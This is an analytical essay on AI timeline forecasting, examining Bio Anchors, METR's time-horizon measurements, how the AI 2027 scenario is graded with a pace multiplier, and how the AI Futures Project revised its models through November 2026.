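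Yudkowsky had also argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's, because either deep learning would pay off soon or people would find something better. Alexander thinks this was basically right. But Yudkowsky gave few numbers, so it is hard to say how much credit he should get. He once offered even odds on 2030, but not entirely seriously.

The frame behind Bio Anchors, in which growth in computation drives AI progress, therefore shows some signs of failure but not all of them. The surprises about growth were in one direction, which Yudkowsky got right. But his frame didn't lead him to predict the boom in spending, whereas Cotra's did. Raising the growth rate also produces new predictions that could turn out to be false. If training runs pass $10^{33}$ FLOP of effective compute around 2030 and AI still can't do most work, the evidence against the frame will be much stronger than it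 is now.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, that a complicated model's result came mostly from assuming that Moore's law (the long-running fall in the price of computing power) would continue. Alexander replied that this was one of many background assumptions, and that the model was useful once people granted it. But nostalgebraist had also briefly noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress mattered and was based on one paper about image classifiers. He was right that the result depended mostly on one or two inputs, though he focused on the wrong one.

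Alexander's sensitivity test in 2022 had missed this. In Astral Codex Ten, he reweighted the anchors, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed economic growth, made the price of computing power fall more slowly and raised algorithmic progress to the rate in the image study. The model looked robust because the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of the changes partly cancelled out. Faster algorithms bring the date forward, while the changes to spending, economic growth and prices push it back. He would have been more likely to notice the problem if he had changed one input at a time and tried values outside the range in the only recent study.

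Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra used fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. He also had two more years of data, which helped him correctly guess that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. Suppose the distance to transformative AI is twelve orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of four. If growth is fixed at 3.6x a year, the chance of covering that distance within 12 years is about 9%. If the growth rate is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.8, the chance rises to about 14%. That difference would matter to anyone planning for early AI, but the median stays at 22 years, because adding uncertainty around a central value doesn't correct it if it is wrong.

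### Would another input have moved instead?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's forecast date in advance. The commenter thought that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted other inputs, perhaps without realising it, until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter noted that Cotra and Carlsmith both later changed their estimates in the same direction as opinion in the field. Cotra had attributed her change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

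Alexander said that looking into this had made him believe it less. He thought Cotra had little freedom to choose a different rate of algorithmic progress, because only one study of it existed, and that her other inputs were more or less correct. In his view, her date would still have been far too late even if she had adjusted the study's figure up instead of down. He slightly overstated the lack of studies, since Cotra also knew of a 2013 paper by Katja Grace. But according to the summary she had, the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months, so the paper wouldn't have led her to a much faster rate.

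The commenter answered that Cotra's later update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. So reasonable versions of the model could have produced an earlier date, and she did have room to steer towards a respectable answer, though this doesn't show that she did. The commenter accepted that the suspicion is very hard to disprove, and noted that both Cotra and Carlsmith had revised their estimates before the release of ChatGPT, when opinion shifted most. A record of the date that each draft of the model produced would help. If inputs tended to change just after a draft gave a startling date, that would be evidence of steering.

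### Changes to METR's time horizon

Alexander used METR's results to rule out the shortest of Cotra's horizons, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures how long tasks take people, whereas Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training. Her shortest horizon was meant to cover the possibility that an AI trained on short tasks might go on to complete long ones, so task length is the wrong measure for ruling it out.

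It can also mislead people about the quantity it does measure, because METR has to estimate time horizons from a fitted curve. METR gives AI systems tasks that take skilled people a known time $t$, and fits the chance of success as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If METR changes the tasks or the fitting method, $h$ can change even though the AI system hasn't.

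METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. *METR Time Horizons* describes the faster estimated progress, about 10x a year instead of 3.3x, as the most relevant news. Some of the speedup was probably real, because METR had already seen signs of one in 2024, though from only six data points.

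New tasks alone can change a trend, even if no single estimate moves much. Suppose one system had a horizon of 10 minutes, and another released two years later had a horizon of 160. That is four doublings, or one every six months. If the same two systems are measured on a new set of tasks and the estimates are 8 and 240 minutes, the doubling time falls to 4.9 months, even though neither system has changed and both new estimates could easily fall within the original confidence intervals.

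In March, METR corrected an error in how it applied regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve stable. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Suppose METR had estimated one system's horizon at 10 hours before the correction and a newer system's at 10 hours after it. Someone comparing the two figures would think that progress had stopped. But the older system's horizon might be 8 hours after correction, so the newer system's would be 25% longer, or about a third of a doubling.

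The third problem is that METR is running out of long enough tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems succeed at almost everything in it. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Beyond that point, the 50% horizon depends heavily on how METR extends the curve.

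If a system succeeds at 90% of four-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks, extending the fitted curve gives a 50% horizon of about 26 hours. If it succeeds at 78% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the horizon is about 20 hours, and at 82% it is about 37. With 50 eight-hour tasks, the difference between 78% and 82% is two tasks, so two more successes could be reported as a near doubling of AI's abilities.

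The measurement limit can also look like a plateau in progress. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". If forecasters plot this as exactly 16 hours, and do the same for later, better systems, progress will appear to level off. They should treat the figure as a lower bound, and they need another measure to tell how far above it a system is. This is one reason the AI Futures Project now also uses coding uplift and revenue.

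METR could avoid mistaking the effect of new tasks for progress in AI by testing the same systems on both the old and new tasks, including some systems whose horizons are well below the longest each set can measure. Its 80% horizon remains usable for now, because AI systems' success rates fall to 80% on much shorter tasks than those on which they fall to 50%. The best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 16 hours in early 2027, so METR will need longer tasks by then.

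## Revising a published model: the case of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times since it published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario gives dates for its events and has been left unchanged, so anyone can grade it. It came with a timelines model, a simulation that gave probabilities for when AI would automate coding. The group replaced that model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has kept revising the new one. It has sometimes changed parameters, structure and measurements in the same month, which makes it hard to tell how each change affected the forecasts.

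### Stretching the story

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the story in *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says a vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but he thinks it is valuable to commit to specific hypotheses even if any particular one is unlikely. The story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

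The group compares events so far with the story and expresses the result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It then stretches or shrinks the rest of the story to match. In the original story, AI takes over all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication in April 2025. At a pace of $m$, that happens $21/m$ months after publication.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Months | Full coding automation |
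|---|---|---:|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average across categories, February 2026 | 36 | April 2028 |
| 0.65 | Overall figure, February 2026 | 32 | December 2027 |
| 0.75 | Average of single predictions, February 2026 | 28 | August 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions, February 2026 | 25 | May 2027 |
| 0.90 | Top of the range, August 2026 | 23 | March 2027 |

The AI Futures Project settled on about 0.65 in its first grading. In August, it raised this figure to between 0.7 and 0.9, and Kokotajlo used 0.75 for his own forecast.

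Dividing by the pace assumes that reality will keep moving at the same speed relative to the story. The group doesn't quite believe this, because it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow. At a constant pace of 0.65, the story's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

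The method also treats lateness as a slower speed instead of a fixed delay. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the story dated to August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, so reality was about a month behind. If that month is a one-off delay, full coding automation slips to February 2027. If reality instead took five months to cover four months of the story, the pace is 0.8 and the date is June 2027. The finding also overstated how closely reality matched the story, which had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5% then and only 80.9% at the end of the year.

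### What the grade depends on

The first grading of AI 2027 covered 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power. The average across all 15 was 75% of the predicted pace. The group preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58–66%. If the seven predictions about computing power were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged 53%. Reducing the weight on computing power from nearly half to a fifth would then lower the overall pace to 63%.

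The group made this choice because it is most uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and it can track those abilities directly. That is a sensible reason, and the choice doesn't seem self-serving because it makes the scenario look worse. But it also brought the result closer to what the graders already believed, since Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was then 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Publishing the weights with the scenario would have removed the doubt about whether those beliefs influenced the choice.

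A graph error made even more difference. The group had published a chart of how METR's 80% time horizon would grow if AI 2027's dates were right, but the curve was wrong. The pace was 0.66 when measured against that curve, and 1.04 when measured against a typical path from the 2025 model that did reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Applied to the whole story, these figures give November 2027 and December 2026, though both come from the same measurements of the same AI systems. Reporting both was useful because the published curve is the right comparison for grading what readers saw, while the corrected path is the right one for testing the model.

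A changed starting value can have the same effect. The group lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI software research (the "uplift") in early 2025. As a result, its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the story. To see how this distorts the pace, suppose uplift rises from 1.2x to 1.5x over some period in the story, while the best estimates now say it rose from 1.05x to 1.25x. Uplift grew by 0.2, two-thirds of the growth in the story, but it ended only a sixth of the way from 1.2x to 1.5x. The group acknowledges that "pace" is a less natural description for this measure than for the others.

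In August the group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions from the average. That makes sense for estimating the current pace of AI progress, but the new figure can't serve as a grade for the whole scenario because it leaves out predictions that missed their deadlines. The group also began estimating public and internal uplift separately. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 0.65 came from faster progress and how much from the new method. Applying February's method to August's data would have separated the two.

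If the rise was entirely real, recent progress has been faster than the average. A pace of 0.65 for the nine months to the end of 2025, and of 0.75 for the full 16 months to August 2026, implies a pace of about 0.88 in the last seven months. At that pace, the remaining nine months of the story would take about ten, and coding automation would arrive in June 2027 instead of August.

The worst miss was on public concern, which didn't increase in the survey the group had chosen. The group wondered whether it should have picked another measure, because AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier. In the comments on the post, a member of the group suggested that perhaps they should have left the category out, because public attention doesn't make AI develop faster. That is a good argument, but it would have been more persuasive if made before the result was known. A reader replied that the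 group's impression came from people unusually interested in AI, and that the survey was more trustworthy.

Some errors can't be scored on a scale of speed. In AI 2027, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the group put the real lead at no more than two months. The story also has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group thinks it would have heard if this had happened. The group's method includes a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it gives no rule for deciding when they have. Without one, the group could keep stretching the timeline of a story about an arms race long after the race had taken another form.

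### Why the pace multiplier is not a proper score

The multiplier measures progress against one path, but the authors assigned probabilities to many. In November 2025 they added a note saying that when they published, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and their medians were somewhat later. If a superhuman coder arrives in December 2027, as a pace of 0.65 roughly implies, that will be later than in the scenario but earlier than Lifland's median of 2030.

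Two people who co-wrote a scenario can also deserve very different scores. Suppose one gave full coding automation by the end of 2027 a 60% chance and the other gave it 20%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.64. If it doesn't, they are 0.36 and 0.04. Both get the same pace multiplier either way, so it gives neither a reason to report an honest probability.

A pace below 1 may not even count against the authors' beliefs. Writing a story step by step, with the most likely next event each time, tends to produce an early ending because delays can be much longer than any time saved. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a median length of five months but a long tail of possible delays. If the lengths follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the logarithm, the most likely length of a single step is

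$$5\,e^{-0.6^2}\approx 3.5\text{ months}$$

A writer who uses that length every time finishes the story in about 17 months. But if the steps are independent, the median for all five is about 29 months, so a writer with perfectly accurate beliefs should expect a pace of about 0.6. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely AI 2027 followed this procedure. A grader needs the full distributions behind the scenario to tell a biased forecast from a story that was likely to run early even if the beliefs behind it were accurate.

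### The 2025 model and its critics

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) was the most detailed attack on the 2025 timelines model. The group had released an updated model on 8 June, 11 days before the critique appeared. In titotal's view, the update answered some of the objections but not most of them.

The main target was the "superexponential" curve for time horizons, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

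$$d\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

months. However large $n$ becomes, this never exceeds $10d$. With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. The inputs that people argue about then matter much less. If the coder is ten doublings away, tripling the horizon it needs adds less than three months, compared with about eight on an ordinary exponential. So the date depends heavily on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter, and titotal considered the arguments for that assumption conceptually flawed. The critique also objected to the group's graphs and to variables the model left out.

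Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared, accepted some of its points and promised several changes to the write-up. He still considered the model the "least bad" available. He thought publishing it let readers see where the group's dates came from and gave others something to improve. But titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the model. Readers asked what they should use instead, since anyone choosing a career or a policy has to assume something about timing.

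Calling a model "least bad" compares it with its rivals, and the obvious rival is an ordinary exponential trend. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praised the critique but defended using imperfect models, reports that its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the group's code. This is a good test of how much that assumption contributes, and it was possible only because the group had published the code. The author also admits to having missed many of the problems that titotal found, so publishing a model doesn't ensure that readers will notice its flaws.

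Another dispute was about how closely a model's curves have to match past data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal demands too close a match in several places. A loose fit to old data may be harmless if the relationship has since changed. But a forecaster who expects the trend to bend upwards can check that against little besides recent data, so a poor fit to recent data is a serious problem.

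### Sorting the revisions by cause

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the replacement model in December. The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The table sorts the main changes from then until August 2026.

| Revision | Change | Cause | Effect on the coding date |
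|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Less help from AI before full coding automation | Changed judgement | Later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder replaces the slightly stronger superhuman coder | Changed definition | Earlier |
| April 2026 | Time horizon doubles faster | New evidence and new measurements | Earlier |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder needs a shorter time horizon | Changed judgement | Earlier |
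| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue join time horizon | New evidence and new structure | Small |
| August 2026 | Model allows for the help AI already gives | Corrected error | Later |
| August 2026 | Forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown | Changed definition | Earlier, if anything |

The error corrected in August came from an assumption that was harmless when the group adopted it. The model had assumed that AI research was advancing only as fast as it would without help from AI. This became false once AI began to help noticeably, and it would have made the model's dates too early.

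The April revision brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project listed its reasons, including results for three new AI systems, but did not say how far each reason moved the dates. A rough calculation can separate the two largest changes for Kokotajlo. Suppose that the 80% time horizon started at 1.5 hours and grew exponentially, and that a year of work is 2,000 hours.

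| Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to Automated Coder | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old: 5.5-month doubling, three-year horizon | 66 | |
| Four-month doubling only | 48 | −18 |
| One-year horizon only | 57 | −9 |
| Both | 42 | −24 |

This implies later dates than his, because the full model lets the trend speed up. But the comparison suggests that roughly a third of the shift came from his being impressed by the AI system Claude Opus 4.6, and the rest from a faster measured trend. A sceptic could accept the faster trend without being as impressed by the system. The separate effects add up to 27 months, while the combined shift is 24, because a shorter doubling time makes the required horizon matter less. Anyone logging such changes should therefore report the effect of each one alone as well as the total.

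Lifland and colleagues gave August medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland that were both earlier than the April medians. But the August forecasts were newly conditioned on no deliberate slowdown, which could have made the medians earlier even if neither forecaster's beliefs about technology had changed.

### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because three methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, had "independently" given him similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the same mistake could have affected all three.

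The three methods rely on the same forecast of capability growth, so their agreement doesn't show that the forecast is right. Each method estimates how capable AI must be to reach the milestone, and the same model then estimates when AI will become that capable. The group tracks capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and took recent growth to be about 15 points a year. Suppose all three methods put the Automated Coder 20 points away. At that constant rate, they all predict that it will arrive in 16 months. If the index starts rising by 30 points a year instead, it will arrive in eight months, and all three predictions will be eight months too late.

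More than one route also relies on data from Anthropic. The estimate of growth in uplift comes from surveys of its staff, and the group used Anthropic's revenue to help choose a growth rate for revenue. Each route needs a guess about the milestone, such as how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, so the unconscious bias the group admits is possible could have affected all three.

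Averaging several methods reduces error much less when the methods share errors. If each method has a standard error of 18 months, the average of three independent ones has a standard error of about 10 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 17 months. Correlated methods also tend to agree whether they are right or wrong, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

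Kokotajlo noted that the pace multiplier gave a similar date, and moved his forecast a month earlier because of it. That method isn't independent either, since uplift, revenue and time horizons are among the measures it includes. But a month is a suitably small adjustment, and because he stated it, readers who distrust the multiplier can undo the change.

### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts again because METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from these estimates. That speedup had been very unlikely under their model, and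 it put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure.

Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August he had moved his forecast for the Automated Coder later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, as he had done with the 2025 model. It now seems that the model's date was already too late. Allowing for unknown errors is a good reason to widen a forecast's range, but it justifies a later date only if past errors have mostly made the dates too early.

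If METR is right, the surprise also bears on the judgement that AI would give less help with research before it could do all the coding. That judgement did the most to lengthen the forecasts in December 2025. The authors explored several explanations for the model's error but couldn't reach strong conclusions, so they don't yet know whether to change a parameter or its structure.

For the time being, the forecasters used several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the old model. The extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Filtering means running the simulation many times and keeping only the runs that match the new evidence. When they kept only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

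Filtering follows Bayes' rule if the model's structure is right, but it can mislead when the structure is in doubt. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs had a speedup that large. The runs that remain have the most extreme parameters, and they will give the wrong date if the real cause was something the model lacks. Such an unlikely result should also have reduced trust in the model. If a competing model had given the same speedup a 20% chance, its odds relative to Kokotajlo's version would have risen at least fivefold.

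All this depends on a measurement with wide error bars. If AI accounts for 80% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times puts AI's share between $1.3^{0.8}\approx1.2$ and $3^{0.8}\approx2.4$. The low end would have surprised few people. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi adds that someone looking only at released AI systems could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased systems are included, but outsiders can't test those.

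Other forecasters can repeat the group's arithmetic, but they can't check much of its reasoning and have to take its main input on trust, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. One of Anthropic's founders said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to a different step. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he became less comfortable with how far people took them. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while many people with later dates think the difficulty comes afterwards, for example in collecting data from other fields. The METR report is not evidence either way about that later stage.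 This is a strong objection to citing the report as support for superintelligence in 2027, but it does not affect the forecast for automating AI research.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but gives a somewhat under 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027. He thinks many people were making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. If so, the size of the November revision partly reflects how much the group had discounted those companies' claims.

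Other measures make AI 2027 look too fast. On the path from the 2025 model that matches the scenario's dates, AI reaches an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. Even if METR's best figure keeps doubling every four months, it will be only about 12 hours by then. Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hadn't published enough detail, while METR's new estimate covers only Anthropic, so both results may be right about different companies.

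Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On typical tasks inside AI companies, it seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. Reported time horizons for the same AI system could therefore differ by a factor of 40 or more, so anyone who bases a pace multiplier on a time horizon needs to specify which tasks were used to measure it.

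### Practices that make a revision checkable

Keeping old versions matters most when a forecaster has replaced a model's forecast with their own. In 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked better, but since November the model's date has looked better to anyone who accepts the new evidence. Scoring both forecasts when the milestone arrives would test whether his adjustments help, which he can't learn if only the latest version is scored.

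The group does much of this already. It keeps dated copies of each forecaster's distributions, and it dated the note it added to AI 2027. But published descriptions can change too. One copy of the December announcement puts the new model's date for coding automation about three years later than the old one's, and another puts it three to five years later. A log of such edits would save readers from having to find them.

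An archive of probabilities would also help readers judge whether someone changes their mind too often. Suppose a forecaster's probability for some event starts at $p_0$ and later takes the values $p_1,p_2,\dots$. By the averaging rule for beliefs, each change should average zero given what the forecaster knew before it. It follows that

$$E\Big[\sum_i(p_i-p_{i-1})^2\Big]\le p_0(1-p_0)$$

For someone who starts at 50%, the limit on the sum of squared changes is 0.25. Moving to 25%, 40%, 50% and then 80% gives about 0.19, which is under the limit. Moving to 15%, 55%, 20% and then 80% gives 0.77. One forecast can exceed the limit through bad luck, but a forecaster who exceeds it on average across many questions is overreacting to news. Medians alone aren't enough for this test, because it measures changes in the probability of a fixed event.

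Forecasters should record their errors in the same units as their forecasts, as Redwood Research's post does well. Its author had expected time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now puts the factor at 20 and considers well over 100 plausible. Readers can see that the error was at least fivefold and decide how much to trust the next estimate.

Saying in advance what would force a revision is harder. When Redwood Research assessed Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, it described what progress would have to look like along the way for the prediction to be likely. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published a list of measures to watch that included uplift studies, so METR's report was the kind of evidence it had said it was waiting for. But the group didn't specify in the list how far any given result would move the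 dates, so it could decide that after seeing the report.

AI 2027 could handle the next measurement better. The speedups used for filtering rose from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 times in November, so the excess over 1 grew by a factor of 3.5 in six months. If that growth continues, AI will be speeding up progress by about 3.5 times in May 2027. Two uncertain points make a poor trend, but each forecaster could state now how likely they think a speedup above 2.5 is, and how their forecast date would change if a team with the same access found that the speedup was still 1.7.
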